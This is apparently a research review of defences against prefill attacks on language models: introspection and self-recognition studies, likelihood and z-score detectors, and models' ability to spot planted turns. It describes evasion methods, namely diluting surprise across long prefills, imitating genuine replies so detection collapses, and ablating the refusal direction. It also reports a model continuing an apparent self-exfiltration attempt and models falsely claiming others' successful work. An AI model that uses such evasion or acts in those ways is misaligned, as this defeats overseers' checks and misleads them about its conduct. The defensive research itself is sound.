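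In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses also came earlier in the answer than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was.

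Some of the answers counted as detections may not be detections. At one setting where Qwen did well, it also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any change to its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections too, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two. The models were probably reacting to an unusual state, whatever its cause.

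A model's alarm for planted text may not work like this. If it did, it would be a poor guide to what to do next, since it might go off for a harmless brace as well as for an offer to help build a weapon. But in Lindsey's prefill experiment, the model's verdict depended on whether the added pattern matched the planted word, so content did matter. The two tests were also sensitive at different layers of Opus 4.1, which suggests that they use different mechanisms.

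One of Lederman and Mahowald's results bears directly on planted text. In their standard script, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." before it is asked about injected thoughts. They replaced "Ok." with a concept word that made no sense there, such as "Bread." Without an injection, the models still never reported an injected thought. They may have been answering the question correctly, since a strange word in the transcript is not an injected thought.

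A model's answers can also understate what its activations contain. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept's pattern while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed an earlier exchange, then removed it before asking the model about it. By default, the model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3%. This rose to 39.9% when the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, compared with 0.8% when no pattern had been added. The signal was strong in the later layers but faded just before the output.

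Refusal training may be one reason models fail to report interference. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Kuo and colleagues used the same kind of edit to make Llama answer harmful requests. An attacker who makes this edit may therefore improve a model's ability to report interference while removing the refusals those reports were meant to trigger.

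### Recognizing one's own writing

A model could also notice text it didn't write by its style, without referring to any earlier intention. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) showed Llama3-8B-Instruct one text at a time, with the instructions for writing it, and asked whether it was the author. On four sets of summaries and continuations, the model told its own texts from human ones with 52% to 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The base model, which was not trained to write as an assistant, did no better than chance.

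The chat model could have judged authorship better by using probability. In the set of continuations, its own text was more probable than the human text in 99% of pairs, after adjusting for length, but its answers were almost unrelated to this difference.

Ackerman and Panickssery traced part of that judgment to a direction in the model's activations. They took texts the model had classified correctly and computed the average difference between its activations for its own texts and for human ones. Adding this direction in the middle layers could make the model claim to have written essentially any text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any. Removing the direction cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. The model's answer also changed when they added the direction only to the tokens of the text it was judging, so the direction affects how the model reads a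 text as well as how it answers.

They propose using this direction as a warning system. They also suggest adding it to tokens the model generates and subtracting it from the model's input, so that a fake earlier reply would look foreign. The second idea requires software that tracks which tokens the model generated, and a company with those records could check them directly. Anyone running an open-weight model could add the direction to planted text.

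A warning based on this direction could also detect whether text is in character for the model instead of whether the model wrote it. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the opposite end were unpleasant or technical. These are roughly the styles that training encourages and discourages in an assistant. The warning might therefore miss a friendly agreement that an attacker planted and flag a harmful answer that the model wrote itself.

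Models have more trouble distinguishing their own writing from other chat models' text than from human text. Once Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, Llama largely lost its ability to tell its own writing from that of other chat models. This matters for prefill attacks because attackers can have another model write their openings, as Struppek and colleagues did for most of their strategies.

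An outside classifier can detect much more from a model's activations than the model reports. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarize news articles in one or two sentences. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to separate its summaries from the human ones published with the articles. Given one summary of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly at least 98.5% of the time, even without seeing the article. Probability alone did nearly as well when the model could see the prompt, but was close to chance for the Llama models when it could not. A test for prefills would not have this problem, because the prompt is always available. But the study compared the models' summaries only with human writing, so the classifier may have learned to recognize machine prose in general.

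Models often do poorly when researchers ask them whether they wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) collected equal numbers of texts from ten models and asked each model which ones it had written. Average accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500, although a model that always said no would have scored 90%. When the models had to pick the author from a list, they were right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. At least 94% of their picks were GPT or Claude models, apparently because of reputation, since their written reasoning often linked those families with high quality.

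*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tests the task closest to spotting an attacker's edit. One model wrote a story, a second changed part of it, and the first then had to find the changed part. Across six frontier models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance, but it depended heavily on which two models were involved and fell as the stories got longer. Unlike a model under attack, these models could assume that the text had been changed and only had to locate the change. Even so, they did worst on insertions near the beginning or end of a story, and a prefill always comes at the beginning of the reply.

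## Detecting a prefill by its likelihood

A likelihood test flags text to which the model assigns too low a probability. The test runs outside the model, so it doesn't require the model to detect the prefill. No published study appears to have tried such a test on prefill attacks. The closest experiments, by Wang and colleagues, measured what models report and how they continue, but not how probable the planted tokens were. For now, the case for the test rests on arithmetic and on results from related detectors.

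### From surprisal to a z-score

The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in bits:

sₜ = −log₂ P_M(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023), a study of reading, defines it as the surprisal to expect before the token appears. Below, Hₜ is the entropy at position t, in bits.

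A token can have high surprisal because it is out of place, or because many tokens would have done equally well, as when a story needs a name for a new character. *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* (2024), which tries to work out whether a text was in a model's training data, makes the same point: a low probability means little where entropy is high. Subtracting the entropy corrects for this. The excess surprisal of a prefill with k tokens is

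E = (s₁ − H₁) + (s₂ − H₂) + … + (s_k − H_k)

At temperature 1, software draws each token with exactly the probability the model computed. The average surprisal at each position then equals the entropy there, by definition. Every term in the sum averages zero whatever came before it, so E averages zero for text that the model sampled itself. Individual replies will still land above or below zero. How far they typically stray depends on the variance of the surprisal at each position, with pᵥ again the probability of token v:

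Vₜ = Σᵥ pᵥ · (log₂ pᵥ)² − Hₜ²

The deviations at different positions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives a z-score:

z = E / √(V₁ + V₂ + … + V_k)

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the average surprisal of a long text from a language model converges to the average entropy. They also argue less formally, treating the tokens as independent, that z should lie more than α from zero at most 1/α² of the time. By that bound, up to one genuine reply in 25 could have a z above 5. If z followed a normal distribution, only about one in 3.5 million would.

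Short prefills can come close to the pessimistic figure. If the model gives one token a 99% chance and another 1%, drawing the second gives a z of about 10, yet this happens once in every hundred draws on average. A company should therefore set its threshold by scoring many genuine replies rather than from a table of the normal distribution.

Obtaining the probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to process the prefill anyway before continuing it. As *The Model's Tell* (2026) explains, a model produces a next-token distribution at every position of its input after the first, and common serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang can return the probabilities. Calculating the entropy and variance requires the whole distribution, which the company running the model has but an outside developer usually doesn't.

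The same z-score, with its sign reversed, already works well for telling machine-written passages from human ones. In *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), it ranked a machine passage above a human one 98.9% of the time, averaged over five open models. Probability without the entropy correction did so 86.8% of the time, and entropy alone was no better than guessing. The detector *FIBER* (2026) still uses this score as its main signal for a whole text.

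But a score near 0 doesn't show that the model wrote the text. In their results, human passages scored close to 0 and machine passages about 3. Text sampled at temperature 1 should also average 0, so the machine passages probably came from settings that favoured likely tokens. When a model predicts human writing well, the writing's log-likelihood will be close to the average implied by the model's predictions. The z-score may therefore miss a prefill that fits the conversation, though it can detect one that doesn't fit.

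### How length hides a planted opening

Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens, so most of the excess in a typical prefill attack should be there too. If a model complies with a request once in N attempts, planting a typical compliant opening adds an excess of about log₂ N bits. That is about 20 bits for a model that complies once in a million attempts, 10 bits for one that complies once in a thousand, and 1 bit for one that complies half the time. The test is therefore weakest on the models that refuse least reliably.

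The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. The model is almost certain to refuse, so the entropy and variance at the first position are close to zero. The attacker plants a first token with a probability of about one in a million, which adds 20 bits. After that the text is unremarkable. Every later token has a surprisal of 1 bit, equal to its entropy, with a variance of 1. For a prefill of 20 tokens,

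z = 20 / √19 ≈ 4.6

and for a prefill of 500 tokens,

z = 20 / √499 ≈ 0.9

If the scores of genuine replies were normally distributed, about two in a million would be above 4.6, but almost one in five would be above 0.9. The attacker has hidden the same opening by adding ordinary text after it. Long prefills are a realistic threat. *J-Anchor* (2026) distinguishes short fixed openings from "deep" prefills, which contain several sentences or part of an answer.

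A test based only on the most surprising token would catch both prefills, since each contains a 20-bit token. To evade this test, the attacker would have to spread the surprise over many tokens. If 100 tokens each have a surprisal of 1.2 bits when the expected value is 1 bit, the total excess is still 20 bits, but no single token stands out. The z-score is then 20/√100, or 2, and about one genuine reply in 44 would score higher.

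| Measure | 20 tokens, one surprise | 500 tokens, one surprise | 100 tokens, surprise spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| z for the whole prefill | 4.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Average surprisal (about 1 bit is normal) | 1.95 bits | 1.04 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Most surprising token | 20 bits | 20 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Highest z in any 10 tokens in a row | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.6 |

Real replies may be easier to test than this, because chat models predict their own text with little uncertainty. G. and Lindsey measured a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token (about 0.03 bits) for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat replies, compared with 1.74 nats (2.5 bits) on ordinary web text. With so little noise per token, one very improbable token would still be detectable in a much longer prefill.

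The link they found between surprise and later entropy points the other way. When they added single tokens of varying probability to a fixed context, the change from the entropy before (H) to the entropy after (H′) roughly followed a straight line with a positive slope a:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (s − H) / H + β

Each odd token in a planted passage would therefore raise the entropy that the test subtracts when scoring the tokens after it. This partly masks the planted text, although nobody has measured by how much in a prefill attack.

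### Other ways to combine the surprisals

The oldest and a simple measure is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. Like the z-score, it changes little when a long text contains a short surprising passage. It is also high for any text that is hard to predict, even if the model wrote it. In the illustration, the 500-token attack has an average surprisal of 1.04 bits, well within the range of genuine replies.

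Using the single most surprising token avoids dilution, but a long genuine reply has more chances to contain a rare token, so the threshold has to rise with length, though only slowly. If surprises become half as common with each extra bit, going from 20 tokens to 500 requires a threshold about 4.6 bits higher. The study of training data suggests counting a token as surprising only if the model was also confident at that position. This would flag an agreement where the model was almost certain to refuse, but not a rare surname.

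Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, use a compromise to decide whether to trust a model's answer to a mathematics question. They average the top 10% of token surprisals, partly so that one odd token cannot dominate the score. But in a prefill attack, one odd token may be the only evidence. In a 500-token text, the score would average the 50 highest surprisals, so a single 20-bit surprisal could raise it by at most 0.4 bits.

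A sliding window scores a few neighbouring tokens at a time, so the rest of a long text doesn't hide a surprise. It can also detect several moderate surprises close together, but it does badly when the surprise is spread thinly across many tokens. In the illustration, any ten tokens of the evenly spread attack have an excess of only 2 bits.

The most promising option in theory compares the model with a second one, Q, that predicts what attackers write:

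R = Σₜ [ log₂ Q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log₂ P_M(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

If Q matched the attackers' writing exactly, no other test could catch more attacks at the same false alarm rate. Perplexity is a special case of this test. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that perplexity is the best possible score for telling a model's text from tokens chosen uniformly at random. This explains why perplexity is so good at finding gibberish, but it doesn't show that perplexity is the best score for detecting a fluent sentence that agrees to help.

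A natural choice for Q is the base version of the same model, which has no safety training and complies readily. Suppose the base model gives the planted first token a probability of 1/4. The token's surprisal is then 2 bits under the base model and 20 under the chat model, so R rises by 18 bits. Qi and colleagues found that chat and base models differ much less after the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Where the two models assign the same probabilities, further tokens leave R unchanged, so even a 500-token prefill doesn't hide the evidence from the first few tokens.

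This score also has a strict limit on false alarms for text that the chat model samples at temperature 1. Over such text, the ratio of Q's probability to the chat model's averages at most 1, so it reaches 2ᵇ in at most one reply in 2ᵇ, whatever the length. For 18 bits, that is one in about 262,000. Ville's inequality extends the limit to a test that checks after every token and stops at the first alarm.

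The limit doesn't cover how many attacks the test would catch, or false alarms on legitimate prefills, which the model didn't sample. Running a second model also takes more compute than reading probabilities the first has already computed. Two real models never assign exactly the same probabilities, and R will fall over a long stretch of text that is more probable under the chat model than under the base model, so the test should keep the highest value R has reached and not just the last one.

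A company should score the prefill separately from what the model adds, whichever measure it chooses, because the model's excess averages zero again once it is generating freely, however harmful the text. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, describe the same problem in models that get stuck repeating themselves. In a loop, the model gives each repeated token a probability near 1, so surprisal and entropy are both near zero, and so is the difference between them. On artificial token streams, a monitor that added up these differences raised an alarm on 42% of the loops and 63% of the healthy streams. They built the streams to expose the mechanism, so the rates may not carry over to real text.

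### What else makes text improbable

Harmless prefills can be as improbable as dangerous ones. Suppose a model asked for JSON would start with an introductory sentence 999 times in 1,000. The opening brace then has a surprisal of about 10 bits, the same amount that a typical compliant opening adds on a model that complies once in 1,000 attempts. The company could exempt braces and code markers, but it could not list every character name or phrase that a developer might put in a prefill.

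Edited drafts raise a similar difficulty. People edit a model's reply because they want words the model didn't produce, so a corrected fact or a blunter sentence may be improbable. Developers also pass along replies written by other models under the assistant label. These replies may have no obvious oddities but differ in many small choices of wording, which produce the same thinly spread excess as the attack in the last column of the table. A threshold low enough to catch that attack would probably flag these replies too.

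A model can later assign a low probability to words it wrote itself. The probabilities depend on everything before the reply, so if a developer shortens the conversation or changes the system prompt, the test scores an old reply in a different context from the one the model wrote it in. If a company updates its model, the new version scores replies that the old version wrote. Splitting the text into tokens again can also give a different sequence from the one the model sampled, and the model may assign the new sequence a low probability.

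Sampling settings can substantially change the test's result. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common, and one below 1 makes them rarer. Suppose that at temperature 1, the model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10% at each of 100 positions. At temperature 1.5, it picks the unlikely token about 19% of the time, so a test that assumes temperature 1 would give the model's own reply an average z of about 2.9. At temperature 0.5, the average is about −2.9, so a planted passage would need a much larger excess to reach the threshold.

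This problem goes away if the test computes entropy from the same adjusted distribution that the software sampled from, because the excess then averages zero, as Ettifouri and colleagues note. Some settings exclude the least likely tokens altogether. If a planted token is one of those excluded, the model could not have produced it there, which is much stronger evidence than a low probability. But the company has to know which settings applied when the model wrote the text, and it may not know them for an old reply that a developer sends back.

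Chen and Li's method for setting thresholds could limit how many harmless prefills a company flags. They score held-out examples with known answers and choose a cutoff that keeps the expected rate of wrong answers below a target. The guarantee holds if new cases resemble the held-out ones. A company could set its cutoff the same way using harmless prefills, without any examples of attacks. If those prefills turned out to be very improbable, though, the cutoff would have to allow such improbable text that many attacks would also pass.

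### From perplexity filters to signs of uncertainty

Likelihood tests for jailbreaks began with user prompts. In 2023, programs that searched for character strings to add to a harmful request usually produced gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that GPT-2, a small older model, gave prompts containing these strings extremely high perplexity. It also gave high perplexity to many harmless prompts, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, which removed most of these false alarms.

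Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters on five models. Both used perplexity, which is higher when text is less likely. One measured it over the whole prompt, and the other took the highest value among windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value for any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so that only the strings added by an attack could trigger an alarm. Both filters caught essentially every attack, but the first also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the second about 9%. The second filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model.

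When the search program also tried to keep perplexity low, almost all the strings it produced at one setting passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further and judges individual tokens in their context. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different models are not comparable, so thresholds from one model don't transfer to another.

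Perplexity filters fail against attacks in ordinary prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a filter at five thresholds in an audit of 3,000 records, including 346 successful jailbreaks. The filter flagged no records at any threshold.

This failure doesn't show how well a test on prefills would work. A prompt filter checks whether a user's message is fluent, and people often write harmful requests in fluent language. A prefill test measures how probable a reply is after the request. A polite sentence agreeing to help is fluent, but a model with strong safety training should give it a very low probability after a request for a weapon, mostly because the attacker put it where the model would have refused. The same sentence would look normal if it were scored without the request, or by a small model without safety training.

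More recent detectors look for uncertainty in the model's output. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use the highest probability the model gives to any candidate for the first token of its reply. They observed that jailbreak prompts tend to lower this probability. On hand-written jailbreaks that set the model's helpfulness against its safety training, their full method ranked attacks and harmless prompts correctly 80% to 97% of the time across six models, compared with about half the time for perplexity.

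The full method adds a short instruction to the prompt saying that the model is a good assistant, and uses a higher temperature to even out the probabilities. Without these steps, the signal was erratic. On one family of fluent, computer-generated attacks, first-token confidence alone was right 89% of the time for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 5% for Vicuna of the same size. A score that far below half means Vicuna was more confident after a jailbreak than after a harmless prompt, so a company would have to check for each model whether high or low confidence indicates a jailbreak.

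Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, add up the surprisals of the first ten output tokens, giving more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence. Jailbreak prompts scored clearly higher than both harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, which models refuse with confidence. The researchers acknowledge that the method has limits on some models and against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attacks to pass it.

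Neither method works unchanged on a prefill. The attacker has written the first token and perhaps the first ten, so the detector would have to start with the first token the model chooses. G. and Lindsey found a hint that some signal remains from that point on. In all eight subject areas, Llama's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when they planted an opening on a topic it had not been asked about than when the same opening answered a matching question. But those openings were harmless and only a few words long. A prefill that names the request and promises detailed steps makes the continuation much easier to predict, and might leave very little uncertainty to detect.

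## How well frontier models recognise altered turns

The original idea was that the model itself would notice the planted words, whereas an outside test needs only the model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured this ability most thoroughly, in a June 2026 study. Four of the six researchers had also worked on a forum post that March, Africa, Souly and colleagues' *Prefill awareness*. *Prefill awareness* described the ability as inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow, and rare in normal conversation unless someone asks. The later results are mostly consistent with this, and they also show what the ability depends on.

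### Questions with nothing to refuse

Wang and colleagues used trivial either-or questions, such as "tea or coffee", so that a refusal of harmful content could not be mistaken for recognition of an altered turn. They also avoided politics, because a model could reject a planted political opinion as out of character. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, of which 1,527 remained after near-duplicates were removed.

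A planted opinion can contradict a model's own only if the model has a settled one, so the researchers asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept the question for that model only if it chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 met this standard on 652 questions and DeepSeek V3 on 346. The researchers dropped any model with fewer than 327 stable preferences, and many others because they did not continue a prefill from mid-sentence. Eight models remained. Each was tested on its own set of questions, so small differences between models mean little.

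The planted text went into the reasoning, the start of the answer or an invented earlier turn. It supported either the option the model normally rejects or, for comparison, the one it normally chooses. In the main test, the model had written the text itself in a separate conversation, where it was told to argue for a given option. The text therefore came from outside the test conversation but was not in another author's style.

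GPT-5 then judged whether the model had resisted, meaning that its final position differed from the planted one. To measure detection, a follow-up question explained what a prefill attack is, and the model had to answer without reasoning first. This question came after the continuation, so it could not have helped the model resist, but the model could use its own continuation as evidence when answering.

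### Missing two in three

Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the opposing texts at the start of its answer, about as many in its reasoning, and 9% in an earlier turn. It flagged none of its genuine replies. The study's main measure gives both kinds of text equal weight:

Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of planted texts flagged + share of genuine texts accepted)

The model flagged 35.2% of planted texts and raised no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is (35.2% + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%, the figure Wang and colleagues report for planted reasoning. The model missed about two in three planted texts, though the score could be misread as meaning it caught that many. A model that never flagged anything would score 50%.

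That is a low rate for a defence against attackers who can try again. If Opus flagged each attempt with an independent probability of 35%, an attacker who tried three times would have a 96% chance of getting at least one attempt past it.

The absence of false alarms is more impressive, but even if Opus judged a genuine reply to each of its 652 questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.5%. At a large company, that rate would interrupt many conversations. The model also wrote the genuine replies unaided, so the result doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms over the braces and character names that developers insert for legitimate reasons.

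Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than Opus, flagging 89% of opposing texts in its reasoning and 66% at the start of its answer. Its false alarm rate was 2.6% for answers and 4.0% for earlier turns. Gemini 3 Flash also detected planted text more often than chance, but wrongly flagged 7.9% of genuine reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing.

The last three are the only open-weight models in the test. This is a problem for the defence, because recognition would be most valuable in open-weight models. The models that recognised planted text best come from Anthropic, which can simply reject prefills.

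### Flagging a text and following it anyway

Across all models, places and directions, balanced detection accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). So a model that is good at spotting planted text is not necessarily good at resisting it. But this correlation compares whole test conditions, so it doesn't show whether a model flags the particular replies in which it resists.

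Wang and colleagues counted the combinations for Opus 4.5 on opposing texts. The figures marked "about" below are calculated from their counts and the detection rates.

| Place of the planted text | Flagged and resisted | Flagged but followed | Resisted, not flagged | Followed, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | about 24% | 11% | 25% | about 40% |
| Start of the answer | about 7% | 28% | 12% | about 53% |
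| Earlier turn | about 5% | 4% | 28% | about 63% |

In 28% of ordinary prefill attacks, which plant the start of the answer, Opus went along with the text and afterwards correctly said that some of the content was not its own. It had resisted in about 20% of the replies it flagged and about 18% of those it didn't. Recognition, at least as this question measures it, made almost no difference to whether the model resisted.

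A company could still make use of those 28%, because its own software can ask the question and withhold the reply.

With planted reasoning, flagging and resisting did go together. Opus had resisted in roughly 69% of the replies it flagged, compared with 38% of the others. The cause could run in either direction, though, because a model that reverses itself creates a contradiction it can notice later. In one example, the planted reasoning leaned towards saltwater but Opus answered freshwater, and it later gave the mismatch as its reason for suspecting tampering.

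Models often resisted planted reasoning and planted earlier turns without detecting them. About 40% of the resisting replies gave the model's usual answer without acknowledging the planted position, and about 63% used a phrase like "actually" or "on reflection" to change position. Even when a model openly corrected the planted text, it could treat that text as its own. After a planted turn in favour of open-plan offices, for example, Opus chose a private nook and explained that its first answer had leaned towards what sounds good socially. This resistance is useful to a defender, but it is a habit of returning to a preference and doesn't require the model to know who wrote the text.

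### What gives a text away

To separate style from content, the researchers had four other models, including GPT-4o, rephrase the planted texts while keeping the position and arguments. They reported the effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another, where the odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p).

Rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 35% to about 72%. Style showed no effect on detection by Gemini 3 Flash. In the pooled results, rephrasing had essentially no effect on resistance once the analysis accounted for which option the text favoured.

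Detection depended less on whether the text opposed the model's preference. For Opus the odds ratio was 1.7, so if it flags 35% of texts that oppose its preference, it should flag about 24% of those that support it. A company that stopped every flagged reply would therefore stop many prefills that already matched the model's preference.

Preference mattered far more for resistance than for detection, with odds ratios from 6.5 for Haiku to 32.4 for Opus. Part of this effect comes from how resistance was measured, because a model that ignores the planted text and gives its usual answer counts as resisting an opposing text but as following an agreeable one. A cleaner comparison adds back questions that Opus had answered less consistently. Opus's resistance rose steeply with the strength of its preference, measured by how many of the seven runs had agreed, while its detection rate stayed flat.

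The test by Wang and colleagues that comes closest to a jailbreak uses 331 questions about ethics and about statements that a power-hungry or deceptive AI might endorse. Opus resisted planted reasoning 86.8% of the time on these questions, up from 48.7% on the trivial ones, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. If it still raised no false alarms, that accuracy means it flagged only about one planted text in 20. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or called the planted text its own mistake, and almost never said that someone else had written the text.

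So the model's values accounted for nearly all of its resistance on the questions where the planted text was most objectionable. But these were questions of opinion and judgment, and a prefill that has to change a verdict may be easier to resist than one that starts a list of instructions.

The researchers also tried absurd styles to find out whether the models with low detection rates could notice any planted text. They had Haiku rewrite the planted texts as pirate speech, in all capitals, and in "uwu" talk, an internet style full of stutters and cute misspellings.

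| Model | Pirate speech | Capitals | "Uwu" talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 55.5% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% | 19.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4% | 3.6% | 42.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-coder | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

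Wang and colleagues conclude that these models can detect tampering if the style differs enough from their own. That fits Gemma, which went from detecting almost none of it to detecting almost all of it. It fits DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-coder less well, since they accepted almost every passage of pirate speech as their own. The researchers add that a strange style may lead a model to role-play, so these rates are not directly comparable with the main ones.

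Opus could also explain its verdicts when the researchers let it reason first. For text at the start of an answer, it cited a style unlike its own in 77% of its explanations and content, such as a claim to have tasted something, in 57%. For earlier turns, it cited style in 69% and a contradiction in 50%. For planted reasoning, it cited an odd structure in 97%, usually the visible block of reasoning, which Opus rarely writes for a casual question. That explanation can't be complete, because the genuine replies the researchers print for this condition contain the same kind of block, and Opus rarely flagged genuine replies.

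### Better questions, advance warnings and better forgeries

The wording of the question changed the results a lot. When the researchers asked Opus only whether it had written every word of its earlier turns, without mentioning attacks, its balanced accuracy fell in every condition. When the question mentioned attacks and Opus could reason before answering, it detected 95% of opposing texts planted in its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 96%. If both figures come from the same test, it wrongly flagged about 3% of genuine replies. For earlier turns, where Opus had been near chance, reasoning or a detailed description of the attack raised balanced accuracy to about 70%.

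A company could therefore make a model like Opus much better at recognising planted text by asking carefully, though this would take some extra computation for every reply it checks. But in the experiment the model had already written its continuation, and could look for inconsistencies between that and the planted text. A check that runs before the model continues would have only the opening to examine, and might do worse.

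Wang and colleagues also warned Opus in the system prompt that some assistant content might have been inserted, and instructed it not to let such content steer it. Resistance to opposing texts rose by 17 to 45 percentage points and detection by 24 to 28. This is the study's best support for the premise that recognition can change behaviour, because an instruction about authorship altered what the model wrote next.

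The warning may instead have made Opus less committed to anything already in the conversation, and one result suggests that it did. When the earlier turn was genuine, Opus wrongly moved away from its earlier answer in 12% of conversations with the warning, compared with 1% without it. A developer would probably remove a warning that had this effect.

Better forgeries, by contrast, lowered detection rates. The model that wrote the planted texts had so far been given only an instruction, with no examples, and its openings often read like advertising copy. The researchers then gave it five genuine replies from the same model to imitate. Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for the start of the answer, and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. Sonnet's fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning and from 66% to 3% for the start of the answer. Resistance also fell, but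 by less.

An attacker can collect five replies to harmless questions with almost no effort. Forging a reply to a harmful request is harder, because a model that reliably refuses produces few compliant replies to copy. But every harmless reply shows the model's tone and formatting, which seem to be most of what the Claude models were responding to.

### Long transcripts and misleading clues

An attacker who can supply a conversation's history can fake many turns of an agent's work instead of one sentence. Wang and colleagues tested this with 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as stealing model weights or sabotaging research. They presented each transcript as the tested model's own history, let the model continue once, and asked whether it had produced the earlier messages. Opus 4.5's answer was no for 88% of the transcripts.

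This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no comparable transcripts that the models had really produced, so they could not measure false alarms. Opus may also have disowned the conduct without recognising that it had not written those turns. Models could also stop without mentioning that anything was wrong. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, yet most models explicitly called out the earlier actions less than 10% of the time. Opus 4.5 did so most often, at about 48%.

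There is some reason to think that a model is more influenced by a text if it believes it wrote it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model. Once Opus 4 believed it had started trying to copy itself out of the company's control, it would generally continue. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself. If that is right, a model that recognised that it had not written such a history could be less likely to continue it.

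The researchers also used harmless transcripts from six known models, which let them measure false alarms. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of conversation and the wording of the question. On software-repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% with a basic question and 52% when told to reason first. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 54% with the basic question to 78% with reasoning and 86% with a detailed description of prefill attacks. GPT-5.2 scored 74% on ordinary chats with the basic question but 41% on software repair, which is worse than guessing. A company that tuned its question on one kind of conversation could not rely on it to work on another.

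Some of the apparent recognition depended on whether the work had succeeded rather than on who wrote it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had worked. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 labelled nearly everything in this setting as not its own, including most of its own successful work. A bias towards claiming successful work is unhelpful for defence, because a well-made attack also looks competent and the model may therefore mistake it for its own writing.

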